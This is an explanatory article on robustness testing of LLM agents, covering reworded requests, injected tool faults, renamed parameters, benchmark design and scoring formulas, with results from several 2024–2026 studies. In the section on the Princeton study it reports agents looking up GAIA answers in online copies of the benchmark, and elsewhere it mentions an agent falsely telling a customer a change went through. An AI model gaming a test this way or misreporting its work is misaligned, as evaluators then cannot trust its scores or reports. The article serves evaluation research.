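# Robustness testing of LLM agents: reworded requests, noisy retrieval, failing tools and changing APIs

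## What does it mean to test an agent outside normal conditions?

Robustness testing of LLM agents means deliberately disturbing an agent's inputs, tools or surroundings to see whether it still does its task properly. A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text in response to text. An LLM agent is such a model working in a loop, choosing an action, reading the result and then choosing again. Most agent benchmarks measure success when the request is clear, the tools respond and the documentation matches the tools, but none of these conditions is guaranteed in real use. A tester therefore makes one controlled change, called a perturbation, keeps everything else fixed and compares the results.

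### The agent loop

A customer writes to an airline's customer-service agent: "Please move my flight to Boston from 20 May to 21 May. My booking code is K4XW2P." The agent has to look up the reservation, find a flight on 21 May, change the booking and confirm the change. The setting comes from *τ²-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of customer-service tasks. *Communication Policy Evolution for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) lists the fourteen tools in the benchmark's airline part, and this request needs three of them: `get_reservation_details`, `search_direct_flight` and `update_reservation_flights`.

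A tool is a function or API (an interface through which one program calls another) that the agent can use. The model itself never touches the airline's database. It receives a text about each tool, and it writes a text that requests a call. For the lookup tool, the text might look like this (the name is real, the rest a made-up example in a common format):

```json
{
  "name": "get_reservation_details",
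  "description": "Return the flights, cabin and passengers of a reservation",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "reservation_id": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "Six-character booking code"
      }
    },
    "required": ["reservation_id"]
  }
}
```

The part under `inputSchema` is the schema, a machine-readable statement of the tool's parameters and their types. Some tools have a second schema for the form of their output. To use the tool, the model writes its name and the argument `{"reservation_id": "K4XW2P"}`. Software around the model then makes the actual call and adds the result to the text that the model reads next:

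```json
{
  "resultType": "complete",
  "content": [
    {
      "type": "text",
      "text": "K4XW2P: economy, 1 passenger. Flight XY118, DEN to BOS, 2024-05-20."
    }
  ],
  "isError": false
}
```

The scaffold is the software around the model that runs the agent loop, passes on tool results and handles errors. Any test of an agent therefore tests the model and scaffold together. For example, a scaffold that retries failed calls without reporting it can make a mediocre model look reliable.

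The loop continues with the agent searching for flights on 21 May. The airline policy in *τ²-Bench* then requires it to list the details of the change and get an explicit yes from the customer before it updates the booking. Once the customer agrees, the agent calls the update tool, reads the result and confirms. The full record of messages, calls and results is the trajectory. A tutorial for DSPy, a library for programming with language models, also uses an airline agent to explain this loop, which it calls ReAct, short for "reasoning and acting".

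The format above comes from the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to servers that offer tools. Anthropic introduced it in 2024, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. By July 2026, its main developer kits had close to half a billion downloads a month, according to the maintainers' release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The shared format also helps testers, who can place software between an agent and a server to alter the messages they exchange without modifying either one.

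### Where disturbances enter

Each piece of text in the example is a place where something can go wrong.

| Place | Normal conditions | A disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| Request wording | "Please move my flight to Boston from 20 May to 21 May." | "cant make the 20th, put me on the boston flight a day later" |
| Retrieved documents | The airline's current page on change fees | Last year's page, with a fee that no longer exists |
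| Tool execution | The lookup returns flight XY118 on 20 May | The lookup times out, or returns 12 May |
| Tool interface | The parameter is `reservation_id` | The parameter is now `booking_ref` |
| Tool set | One lookup tool among fourteen tools | A second, nearly identical lookup tool appears, or an unfamiliar one replaces the first |

The row on documents applies to agents that search for information before acting, for instance in an airline's help pages. The last two rows are easy to underrate because nothing in them is broken. If a parameter is renamed and the new schema is accurate, the model has the information it needs. The specification in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) lets a server change its tool list and announce the change so that the agent's software fetches the new list. Errors can occur when the software keeps an old copy, or when the model uses an old name from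 training or from earlier in the run.

### What makes a perturbation fair

If the disturbance turns the task into a different task, or an impossible one, the agent's score no longer measures robustness.

The goal therefore has to stay the same. "Put me on the Boston flight a day later" asks for the same change as the original request. "Is there a flight to Boston on the 21st?" shares most of the words but asks only for information. A good agent would search, answer and stop, and a scorer that looks for a changed booking would wrongly count this as a failure. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan" as an example of two requests with the same meaning. It also includes changes to the environment that preserve meaning, such as reordered data fields, renamed parameters and new date formats. But a new date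 format can change the meaning if it is ambiguous. If a tester rewrites 5 June as 05/06, an American reader will take it as 6 May.

The agent must also still be able to reach a correct outcome, even if it isn't the one the customer wanted. If the update tool times out once, the agent can try again. If the search for direct flights is down, it can use another tool to search for flights with one stop. If the reworded request leaves out the new date, the agent should ask for the date. If the update tool fails on every call, the agent can't change the booking, so the best outcome is to hand the customer over to a member of staff, which the airline setting has a tool for. A scorer that only checks the database for the new flight would give that handover a zero, the same score as an agent that falsely tells the customer the change went through.

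The last condition, that the change resembles something that happens in use, is the hardest to establish. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) based their mix of injected faults on problem reports from public MCP projects. These reports are a better basis than a designer's intuition, but people mostly report faults that persist, so the researchers treat the mix as a stress profile rather than an estimate of how often tools fail in operation.

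### Accident, attack, capability and chance

Misleading text can reach an agent by accident, as when a fee table is out of date, or through an attack, as when someone plants a page to make the agent issue refunds. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) classes an attack as a malicious external fault. Testers can sample accidental faults and average the results, but an attacker looks for the worst case and adapts to defences. A good average under accidental faults therefore gives little assurance against an attacker, who needs to find only one weakness. Rabanser and colleagues and Iannillo and colleagues both leave attacks out of their tests, and the subject here is also accidental disturbance.

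Robustness is also distinct from capability, which is how much the agent can do under good conditions. Suppose one agent completes 90 of 100 booking changes normally and 60 when tools malfunction, while another completes 55 and then 53. The second is more robust, but it is still the worse choice for almost any airline because it completes fewer changes in both conditions. A report that gives only the relative loss or only the score under normal conditions leaves out part of this comparison.

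A model's output varies from run to run, even on identical input, so an agent that fails after a rewording might also have failed on a second try at the original wording. Rabanser and colleagues use "consistency" for steadiness under identical conditions and measure it separately from robustness. An agent with a 60% success rate on 100 tasks may solve the same 60 every time, or solve each task on six attempts out of ten. In the second case, a tester needs to run both the original and perturbed versions repeatedly before attributing a failure to the perturbation.

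### Faults and failures

Much of the vocabulary predates language models and comes from dependability engineering, the study of how computing systems go wrong and how they can keep working anyway. Avižienis and colleagues define a failure as the event in which a system's service departs from correct service, an error as the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault as the cause of the error. The failure of one component is a fault for whatever depends on it.

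In the airline example, a database server runs out of memory. This fault causes the lookup tool to fail by returning no reservation. The tool's failure is an external fault for the agent. The agent fails if it tells the customer that no such booking exists, but not if it retries and gets the data, because then the customer never notices the problem. Avižienis and colleagues define robustness as dependability with respect to external faults, which fits agents well. Causing such faults on purpose is called fault injection.

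Some tool failures announce themselves and others don't. Avižienis and colleagues speak of signalled and unsignalled failures; the more common words for agents are explicit and silent. A timeout or an error code is explicit. A lookup that returns 12 May instead of 20 May, in perfect format, is silent. An output schema is no protection here, since it checks the form of a date and both dates have the right form. (In the older engineering usage a "silent failure" means that no output arrives at all. For an agent, that case usually ends as a timeout, so it becomes explicit as soon as the scaffold stops waiting.)

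Even an explicit failure helps only if the model sees the error. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) returns problems with the request itself, such as an unknown tool name, as protocol errors, which the agent's software may or may not show to the model. It returns problems during execution as ordinary results with `isError` set to true and a message that the model can act on. The specification gives the example of a rejected departure date, where the message includes today's date and the requirement that the departure be in the future. An accepted change to the standard, *1303 input validation errors as tool execution errors*, classified invalid arguments as execution errors so that models could correct their own calls.

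Faults also differ in how long they last. For tool calls, Iannillo and colleagues define a transient failure as one that soon clears by itself, a permanent failure as one that recurs on every call until somebody repairs the cause, and an intermittent failure as one that comes and goes in bursts. Retrying is the right response to a transient timeout but wastes money on a permanent one. The first timeout may look the same in every case, so the second attempt is partly a diagnosis. If the error comes back, the agent has more reason to try another tool or hand over the task.

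### From reworded prompts to injected faults

Researchers first tested the robustness of language models by misspelling or rephrasing a prompt and checking whether the answer changed. PromptBench (2023) is a well-known collection of such tests. *AgentPerturb* (2026) credits this work with showing that small changes in input can substantially affect output. But checking a single answer reveals little about an agent, because a mistake at its second step may not matter until the ninth.

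*RoTBench* (Ye, Wu and colleagues, 2024) was an early robustness test that focused on tools. It paired 105 user queries with a pool of 568 tools and corrupted the names of tools and parameters without changing what the tools did. At the Slight level, names contained typing errors. At Medium, names were reversed or replaced with random strings. At Heavy, names were shuffled among the tools, so that each pointed to the wrong description, or new compulsory parameters were added. Union combined one kind of noise in the tool names with one in the parameters. Six models and three university students took the test, and the students had the same documentation as the models. The models were GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4, and two versions each of ToolLLaMA-2-7B and NexusRaven-13B. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the two OpenAI models and the students chose the right tool.

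| Noise level | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 75.24 | 80.00 | 88.57 |
| Slight | 59.05 | 77.14 | 88.57 |
| Medium | 69.52 | 84.29 | 88.57 |
| Heavy | 56.19 | 60.00 | 85.71 |
| Union | 53.33 | 58.10 | 85.71 |

Between Clean and Union, the six models lost about 20 points on average and the students lost 2.86. GPT-4 did better with meaningless names than with correct ones, and much worse with shuffled names. Apparently, it relied on the description when the name was a random string, but was misled when the name was plausible and wrong. When names contained typing errors, the GPT models tended to correct them, for example by changing `predOict_aTge` to `predict_age`, a tool that did not exist. Such corrections made up 29% of GPT-4's tool-selection errors at the Slight level and 34% of GPT-3.5-turbo's.

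The test was only partly realistic. Typing errors and new compulsory parameters do occur in real software, but a wholesale shuffle of names, which caused much of the drop in scores, is unlikely outside a laboratory. The main results also cover only the first tool call, so a model that wrote `predict_age` could not read an error message and try again. Ye and colleagues did check whether experience within a run would help GPT-4. After two example rounds of interaction, its scores rose by 22.91 points on average but varied more between noise levels (the standard deviation rose from 8.14 to 12.56). The human baseline came from only three students, and all six models are long out of date. The scores are therefore no use as a measure of current agents, though the distinction between performance under clean conditions and stability under noise is still used.

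In 2026 the field grew quickly, and tests moved from perturbing names to perturbing the whole interaction. *Bench2Robust* (2026), an August paper on how agents recover, already cites *Beyond Perfect APIs* from January, *Learning to Act under Noise* (2026) from May and *Beyond Function Calling* from June. The May paper describes AgentNoiseBench, a benchmark that divides noise into user noise and tool noise. Noise consistently lowered performance across a wide range of models. *ToolRobustBench* (2026) has 15,456 test cases, each with one family of perturbation. Success rates were high without perturbations but fell sharply with them, most of all when they affected what the tools returned. The tools run locally and behave the same way every time, which makes the results repeatable but the conditions milder than those of a live API. By October, *AgentPerturb* was applying perturbations to long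 professional tasks in investment banking, consulting and corporate law, and tracing individual failures through the model's reasoning, its tool calls and the resulting changes.

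## How is a stress test built and scored?

Most stress tests start from an existing agent benchmark. The tester disturbs each task and attributes any drop in the success rate to the disturbance. That attribution is easy to get wrong, and published tests vary widely in how they guard against this mistake.

### Tasks with a checkable outcome

The benchmark needs an outcome that software can check, such as the state of an airline's booking database after the conversation ends. The agent's final message is a poor substitute because its wording varies even when the agent's actions don't. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, gave six models the same office tasks ten times, and fewer than 5% of the final messages matched word for word.

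A check of the end state can still be too lax. Suppose a booking call times out after the booking has gone through, and the agent books again. If the check only tests whether the right flight is booked, the run will pass even though the customer has paid twice. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which presents a benchmark of 507 business tasks, avoids this by counting a run as a success only if it makes exactly the required changes and no incorrect extra ones.

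The benchmark's answers need checking too. Cuadron and colleagues (2025) found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-Bench, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. Accuracy was higher on those tasks, but robustness didn't reliably improve. This is roughly what one would expect, because robustness is a ratio and a task that the agent can't pass in either version adds nothing to either count.

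### Making the disturbed twin

*AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) automates this step. Its categories of noise come from logs of real conversations between users and agents. User noise covers ambiguous or contradictory instructions, irrelevant detail, changes of topic and questions that test the limits of the agent's knowledge. Tool noise covers failed calls and results that are incomplete, wrong, misleading or padded.

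A language model then writes the noise. It receives a user message or a tool result and returns a disturbed version. Wang and colleagues leave this model's parameters alone and revise only its instructions, searching for the ones that do the most damage to a strong reference agent (their example is OpenAI's o3) while the task stays solvable. With θ for the instructions and G(x; θ) for the disturbed version of a text x, the search is:

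```
choose θ to maximise   performance lost by the reference agent on G(x; θ)
subject to             the task with G(x; θ) is still solvable
```

They then freeze the instructions and use them for every agent in the test. Noise tuned to each agent would make the scores impossible to compare.

The categories come from real logs, but the search favours the harmful examples within each category, so the scores are closer to an agent's performance in bad conditions than in average ones. Some kinds of noise also make it harder to guarantee that a task can be solved. For example, a customer may ask for a flight on the 21st and later for one on the 22nd. The benchmark keeps the original goal, so an agent that sensibly follows the latest instruction may lose the point.

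He, Dong and colleagues (2026) require more evidence before they accept a test case in *SSCBench*. They put false values into tool results and record a witness for each case. A witness is a continuation of the disturbed run, using only the agent's own tools and permissions, in which evidence against the false value appears before the agent has to use that value. A successful clean run doesn't count because it doesn't test the disturbed environment. The witness doesn't have to finish the task, so it proves only that an agent could have noticed the fault, not that a particular agent saw the evidence. For a broken tool, the natural equivalent would be a recorded run that completes the task by another route.

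### Placing the fault

A tester can inject faults at random or at a fixed point. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) wraps each tool in software that draws a random number before every call and, depending on the number, lets the call through normally, returns an error or returns an altered result. This covers many situations with little effort, but many runs have no faults. At the 17.5% failure rate of Gupta's medium setting, a run with five calls has a 38% chance of having none (0.825⁵). An agent that makes more calls also encounters more faults, so two agents at the same setting don't face quite the same test.

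Injecting a fault at a fixed point exposes agents to it more evenly. Tying the fault to a named event, such as the first reservation lookup, is safer than tying it to "the fourth call", because agents don't always make their calls in the same order. Wang and colleagues injected noise early, midway or late in runs by Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and LongCat models, and midway noise hurt most of the models more than early or late noise did. They attribute this to agents still being cautious at the start and having few choices left at the end, which is plausible but untested.

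A tester who injects faults at random should log the seed, the number that starts the random generator, so that others can repeat the same draws. The same draw can still hit a different call if the agent takes a different path, so the log also needs to show which call each fault hit and whether the altered result reached the agent. He et al. tracked this and found that the fault took effect in 1,189 of their 1,191 runs.

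In the airline tasks in *AgentNoiseBench*, the scores under boundary probing match the clean scores to the decimal for all 16 models listed. Independent runs would almost never produce this result. Perhaps the noise never reached the agents, or the column repeats the baseline. In either case, the matching scores are not evidence of robustness.

### Why one run of each version is not enough

Yagubyan's study included no perturbations, so it shows how results can vary when nothing has changed. GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.3 70B each ran 19 tasks ten times, for 1,140 runs in all. The simulated tools always returned the same output for the same input, so all the variation came from the models.

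Agreement between runs on which tools to call, and in what order, averaged 0.87 on a scale where 1 means all ten runs matched. Agreement on the arguments in the calls averaged only 0.69. When two runs diverged, they did so within the first two steps 60% of the time. Overall, 77.1% of runs were correct. The share was 90.2% where a model's tool sequences agreed closely across runs and 61.2% where they didn't. Variation in the arguments showed no clear relation to success, probably because much of it was harmless, such as a differently worded search.

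If a tester ran each of these tasks once without a fault and once with a fault at step four, many of the paired runs would differ before the fault occurred, and the tester could easily blame the fault for whatever followed. Vague requests make this problem worse. Argument similarity was 0.52 on deliberately ambiguous tasks such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow", compared with 0.72 on the others. A rewording that makes a request vaguer may therefore make runs vary more as well as fail more often, so the reworded version may need more runs than the original.

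The study is small, its models date from 2024 and 2025, and it scored correctness partly by matching text patterns. It also used only one temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next word. Setting the temperature to zero doesn't eliminate variation between runs, though. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents built on Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview and Devstral-2 ten times per configuration on 500 programming tasks. Scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the best and worst of ten identical runs, and the spread persisted at temperature zero. On one task at that setting, two runs of Qwen3-32B wrote the same first 93 tokens (words or pieces of words). One then continued with "Let me search", looked in a single file and failed. The other continued with "Let me check", looked through the whole directory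 and succeeded.

A steady average score can hide inconsistent results on individual test cases. *AgentLens* (2026) reports five runs of an unchanged coding agent using GLM-5.1. The agent's overall quality score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale, but 16 of the 32 test cases passed in some runs and failed in others. Of the rest, 15 passed every time and one failed every time.

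Smaller losses take more runs to detect. Bjarnason and colleagues calculated how many runs are needed to detect a real difference 80% of the time at the usual 5% significance level. Their figures match the standard formula n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ²/δ², where n is the number of runs per agent, σ is the standard deviation of the score between runs and δ is the difference to detect. At their median σ of 1.5 points on 500 tasks, each agent needs two runs to detect a 5-point difference, nine for a 2-point difference and 36 for a 1-point difference. With 100 similar tasks, σ would be about 3.4 points, and even the 5-point difference would take about eight runs per agent.

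Testing faults only on tasks that the agent has already solved would give a misleading measure of lost success, because some of those tasks would fail on a second run even without a fault. An agent with an 80% chance of success on each of 100 tasks will solve about 80 of them. If it repeats those 80 with no fault, about 16 will fail by chance, an apparent loss of 20%. The method does suit the purpose of He and colleagues, who ask whether the agent relied on the false value.

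The better design is to run both versions of every task several times and compare the success rates task by task, so that differences in difficulty between tasks don't blur the comparison. *Trajectory-Level Speculation with Semantic Verification for Tool-Using Agents* (2026) compares two agents, but its method for estimating uncertainty applies directly here. The tester draws as many tasks as the benchmark has, allowing repeats, keeps all the runs of each drawn task under both conditions, and recomputes the difference in success rates. After doing this 10,000 times, the tester reports the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. Runs that crash or never finish count as failures.

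### The formulas

Four scores cover most of what the studies report. Acc is the share of runs that succeed, n the number of runs per task and c the number of those that succeed:

```
robustness ratio = min(Acc_pert / Acc_clean, 1)
relative loss    = (Acc_clean − Acc_pert) / Acc_clean
recovery rate    = runs that found a valid way around a fault / runs that met one
pass^k           = average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k)
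```

This form of the ratio comes from Rabanser and colleagues. The cap at 1 keeps an agent from earning a bonus when it happens to do better under perturbation, but it also hides signs of a flawed comparison. In the delivery tasks of *AgentNoiseBench*, o3 scored 39% on clean tasks and 55% when the user changed topic. The uncapped ratio of 1.41 suggests that the baseline was unlucky or the perturbed tasks were easier, but the capped ratio is simply 1. When a tester averages many capped ratios, chance results above 1 no longer offset those below it, so even an agent unaffected by the perturbation will average a little below 1.

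A robustness ratio calculated over all runs changes with the fault injection rate, even if the agent's skill stays the same. Suppose an agent completes 80 of 100 tasks under clean conditions and 60 under random faults. Its robustness ratio is 60/80 = 0.75, a relative loss of 25%. But the log shows that a fault occurred in only 50 of the runs. In 40 of those, the agent would have succeeded without the fault, but it succeeded in only 20. The ratio among exposed runs is 20/40 = 0.5, so when a fault occurs, the agent fails half the tasks it would otherwise have completed.

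The tester can't observe whether a single run would have succeeded without faults, so they have to estimate this from repeated clean runs of the same 50 tasks. Comparing runs that happened to hit a fault with runs that didn't would bias the estimate, because long tasks involve more calls and so hit more faults.

The recovery rate is also calculated only from exposed runs, but it is a different score. In the example, at most 40 of the 50 exposed runs could have succeeded, however well the agent handled the fault. An agent may also recover from a fault and then fail for an unrelated reason. Some researchers count recoveries per fault instead of per run, which gives a different figure when one run contains several faults. None of these scores includes the extra calls and time needed for recovery.

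pass^k measures something else again, the chance that an agent succeeds on all of k attempts at the same task. τ-bench introduced it in 2024 for work such as customer service, where succeeding now and then is no use. If the chance of success on a task is p, then k independent runs all succeed with probability p^k. It is tempting to put the observed success rate in place of p, but that gives too high an answer on average. Suppose four of five runs succeed. The success rate is 0.8, and 0.8³ is 0.512. The formula above counts instead: there are ten ways to pick three of the five runs, and four of them leave out the failure, so pass^3 is 0.4. More runs shrink the gap. With 16 successes in 20 runs, the number of runs per task in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, the two methods give 0.512 and 0.491.

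Pass^k is calculated for each task and then averaged over tasks, and the order matters. An agent with a 60% success rate has a pass^3 of 0.6 if it always solves the same 60% of tasks, but only 0.216 if it solves each task 60% of the time.

Rabanser and colleagues use a related consistency score, the average of (2p − 1)² over tasks, where p is the agent's success rate on a task, estimated from five runs. The squared term is 1 for a task that the agent always or never solves and 0 for one that it solves half the time. An agent that fails every task therefore gets a perfect score, so the score means little without the overall success rate.

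### What *AgentNoiseBench* found

*AgentNoiseBench*, a paper by Wang and colleagues at the machine-learning conference ICML, tested 24 models four times per task on samples from τ²-Bench, VitaBench (which includes delivery and in-store services) and two sets of questions that require several searches. The average relative loss was 20.8%, with losses of 24.1% on VitaBench, 21.2% on τ²-Bench and 16.8% on the search questions. The table gives τ²-Bench scores for five of the models, with the robustness ratio in brackets.

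| Model | Clean | Tool noise | User noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max, thinking | 0.87 | 0.56 (0.64) | 0.78 (0.90) |
| GPT-5.2, thinking | 0.81 | 0.61 (0.75) | 0.72 (0.89) |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet, thinking | 0.73 | 0.57 (0.78) | 0.65 (0.89) |
| o3 | 0.70 | 0.57 (0.81) | 0.68 (0.97) |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.56 | 0.30 (0.54) | 0.50 (0.89) |

Tool noise lowered scores more than user noise did. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model can often repair a muddled request from general knowledge, but can learn what the database contains only from its tools. Tool noise also changed the ranking. Qwen3-Max had the best clean score, but under tool noise GPT-5.2 overtook it and two models with much lower clean scores matched it. o3 kept the largest share of its score under tool noise of any model tested, which is odd if o3 was the reference agent that the noise was designed to hurt.

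Some of the more detailed conclusions look doubtful. Wang and colleagues write that models in thinking mode, where they reason at length before acting, were less robust in most scenarios. But in their averages for τ²-Bench with tool noise, six of the eight models tested both with and without thinking kept a larger share of their score when thinking. Wang and colleagues also call contradictory instructions the most harmful user noise, but in the retail tasks, ambiguity hurt every listed model more. Failed calls were the most harmful tool noise, with an average score of 0.31.

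They also propose a stricter measure that counts a run as successful only if the outcome is right and no step deviates because of the noise. This excludes lucky successes, but it also fails an agent that follows a misleading result for one step, then notices and corrects itself. Many operators would count that recovery as good behaviour.

### *ReliabilityBench* and its three settings

Gupta varies repetition, wording and faults together. The score R(k, ε, λ) is the average pass^k when requests are reworded at strength ε and faults are introduced at strength λ. At ε = 0.1, the request has synonyms, reordered constraints or new date formats. At ε = 0.2, it may also be fully paraphrased, include irrelevant information or be corrected partway through. At λ = 0.2, 15% to 20% of tool calls go wrong through timeouts, rate limits (refusals after too many requests), partial or outdated data, or a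 changed response format.

Gupta decides whether two runs had equivalent outcomes by borrowing from metamorphic testing, a method for checking software when the right output is hard to write down. The tester changes the input in a way that should have a known effect on the output, then checks for that effect. In this case, rewording a request should not change the final state, whatever steps the agent takes. One task is to book Bob the cheapest flight from London to Paris, when one flight costs 300 and another costs 500. The check, as written, passes if there is a confirmed reservation in Bob's name on the cheaper flight, so it would also pass an agent that booked both.

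The experiment covered 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and e-commerce, with two runs per condition. It tested only two models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, which date from 2024 and were already old when the paper came out in January 2026. Each model ran in the ReAct scaffold, a plain loop of reasoning and acting, and in Reflexion, which adds a step where the model reflects on its failures.

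Gemini 2.0 Flash succeeded in 155 of 160 runs (96.88%) with the original wording and 141 of 160 (88.12%) at ε = 0.2, counting runs with and without faults together. GPT-4o's success rate was within two points of Gemini's at every level of rewording. When the fault level rose from zero to λ = 0.2, the success rate fell by 7.5% for ReAct and 10.0% for Reflexion. ReAct recovered from 38 of 47 faults (80.9%) and Reflexion from 35 of 52 (67.3%), so the added reflection didn't help here and may have hurt.

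The drop from rewording is large enough to take seriously, at least for these models and tasks, but the difference between fault types is not. Gupta concludes that rate limits do the most damage, because agents succeeded in 93.75% of runs with rate limits alone and 98.75% with timeouts alone. Each figure rests on 80 runs, so the difference is four runs. Gupta also reports a pass^2 for Gemini of 96.88% with no disturbance and 84.0% with both rewording and faults. Each condition has only 40 pairs of runs, and no whole number of pairs out of 40 gives either percentage.

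The evidence is even weaker for Gupta's advice to expect 70–80% in production from an agent that scores 90% on a benchmark. The tasks are synthetic and the fault rates are presets. How much an agent's performance drops in production depends on how often its own tools fail, which this experiment didn't measure.

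## Does rewording a request change what an agent does?

It often does, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the task, the grader and the quality of the paraphrase. The property at stake is paraphrase invariance: requests that mean the same should lead to equivalent outcomes. Because agents vary from run to run, the definition has to compare chances of success, not single results:

```
for every wording x′ that means the same as x:
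P(success | x′) = P(success | x)
```

The agent may take different steps for different wordings, as long as the right booking exists at the end. An agent that always fails also satisfies the equation, so the success rate has to be reported with it.

### How a rewording misleads an agent

In *ToolRobustBench*, `calculate_route` and `estimate_travel_time` take the same arguments, but the first returns a route and the second returns a duration. In one task, a user who wants to go from a hotel to an expo by metro asks for "the way to go, not just the time". The user could make the same request by writing, "how do i get to the expo from the hotel, metro, and dont only tell me how long it takes". That version ends with "how long it takes", which could lead a model to choose `estimate_travel_time` by mistake.

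Rewording can also make an agent get a tool argument wrong or miss a constraint. In one example from the study by Rabanser and colleagues, a customer wants a flight from New York to Seattle that leaves after 11 AM, with three checked bags. If the customer types "checking 3" without the word "bags", the agent may leave the baggage field at zero. If the customer mentions the departure time only in an aside about not being a morning person, the agent may treat it as small talk and book the 9 AM flight. Both errors are the agent's fault, because the customer gave the information.

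Sometimes an agent fails because the paraphrase leaves out information it needs. In a strongly reworded version of the same request from Rabanser and colleagues, the customer says "I'll have a few bags with me---three total". This version drops the word "checked", so the customer could well mean cabin bags. An agent that books no checked baggage will fail even though it has interpreted the new request reasonably.

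Another of their examples leaks information to the agent. The original question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, so the agent has to work out the country and then the city. One paraphrase asks, "whats the population of paris according to recent census data", which removes most of the reasoning. Lost information makes agents look less robust than they are, while leaked information makes them look more robust, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

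### Checking that two requests are equivalent

The easiest safeguard is to tell whoever writes the paraphrases to keep the meaning the same. Rabanser and colleagues used GPT-4o and told it to preserve all the original information. Their software then stripped formatting and discarded variants under ten characters, but neither step checks meaning, and the Paris example got through.

*ToolRobustBench* builds its variants from templates. Each altered request keeps the correct tool, arguments and result from a clean request that the software has already run successfully. A correct answer therefore exists, but the altered request may no longer match it, so trained annotators also reviewed 140 records covering every type of perturbation.

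For a stricter check, a tester could ask someone who hasn't seen the original to read the paraphrase and list the goal, every value and every constraint. Comparing that list with the task's specification would reveal both the missing "checked" and the added "Paris". This takes more work, but only once per paraphrase, since the same paraphrases can be used to test every model.

### What the Princeton study found

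Rabanser and colleagues, at Princeton University, have the broadest results on rewording alone. They tested 15 models:

- from OpenAI, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, o1, GPT-5.2 with and without reasoning, and GPT-5.5
- from Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2.5 Flash, 3.1 Pro and 3.5 Flash
- from Anthropic, Claude 3 Haiku, 3.5 Haiku, Sonnet 4, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.7

The agents worked on the 26 τ-bench airline tasks without known errors and on 165 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants. GAIA questions have short factual answers, but finding them can require web searches, code and several kinds of file. The protocol calls for five runs of each original task and five paraphrases of it. The main results use one of four available paraphrase styles, called naturalistic, which imitates real typing with abbreviations, typos, fragments and self-corrections. On τ-bench, a language model plays the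 customer and keeps to the new style in its later messages. Temperature was set to zero for the models that allow it.

Prompt robustness is the capped robustness ratio measured with paraphrased requests. On Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online leaderboard, scores average 0.82 across the 15 models on GAIA and about 0.90 on τ-bench. The GAIA scores range from 0.66 to 1.00, and only four models reach 0.9. The same models mostly scored close to 1 when the testers made tools fail.

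The table shows three models with both scores available. The GAIA scores come from Princeton's *Benchmark* page for that test, and the τ-bench scores come from the tracker's pages for GPT-5.5, GPT-5.2 and Claude 3 Haiku. GPT-5.2 is the version without reasoning.

| Model | GAIA accuracy | GAIA prompt robustness | τ-bench accuracy | τ-bench prompt robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 62.8% | 0.91 | 79.5% | 1.00 |
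| GPT-5.2 | 33.2% | 0.73 | 60.3% | 0.87 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 12.9% | 0.66 | 20.5% | 1.00 |

Claude 3 Haiku has a perfect robustness score on τ-bench because it fails about four in five tasks whether or not the request is reworded. GPT-5.2's score of 0.87 is also weaker evidence that rewording matters than it seems. The protocol specifies five runs per task, but the τ-bench percentages only correspond to whole numbers of successes if each task was run three times, giving 78 attempts for each wording. If so, GPT-5.2 succeeded 47 times with the original wording and 41 times with the paraphrases, a difference that could easily be chance.

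The losses on GAIA are harder to dismiss because it has more than six times as many tasks. GPT-5.2's accuracy on GAIA fell from 33% to about 24%.

Rabanser and colleagues attribute the difference between the two benchmarks to how many chances each gives the agent to go wrong. An airline agent has few tools and few valid sequences of calls, so it tends to make the right calls even when it slightly misreads a request. On GAIA, a slightly different reading can lead the agent to run a different web search, and each later step builds on the results. The researchers conclude that an agent that looks robust in a controlled setting may be fragile when nothing constrains what it does.

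This is plausible, but the benchmarks differ in other ways that would produce the same pattern. An airline agent can ask the customer what they meant, and must confirm the details before changing a booking under airline policy, whereas an agent answering a GAIA question has nobody to ask. GAIA scoring also requires an exact match with the reference answer after some format clean-up, so if a paraphrase makes the requested answer format less clear, the agent can find the right fact and still be marked wrong.

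Some agents may also have recognised the GAIA questions. The Princeton team found many cases of agents going straight to an online copy of the benchmark to look up the answer, and it blocked the common copies for the final results. If it missed a copy, or if a model had memorised a question in training, the agent could match the original wording more easily than a paraphrase. The loss would then be real but unrelated to how well agents understand users. Testing the explanation about constraints would require keeping the tasks fixed and varying only the number of tools and paths open to the agent, which this study didn't do.

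The ratio also averages over paraphrases. If one wording helps an agent and another hurts it, the effects can cancel out in the score, even though users who choose the second wording get worse results. Running five paraphrases and five repeats of the original request would be enough to look for this. If results vary more across the paraphrases than across the repeats, the wording matters even when the average doesn't change.

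### Misread request or strict grader?

Rewording caused a larger drop in a test of single tool calls. In *On the Robustness of Agentic Function Calling* (2025), Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor rephrased queries from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a widely used benchmark that checks whether a model writes the right call. Scores fell by 13–19%, and much of the drop came from parameter values that didn't match the expected ones.

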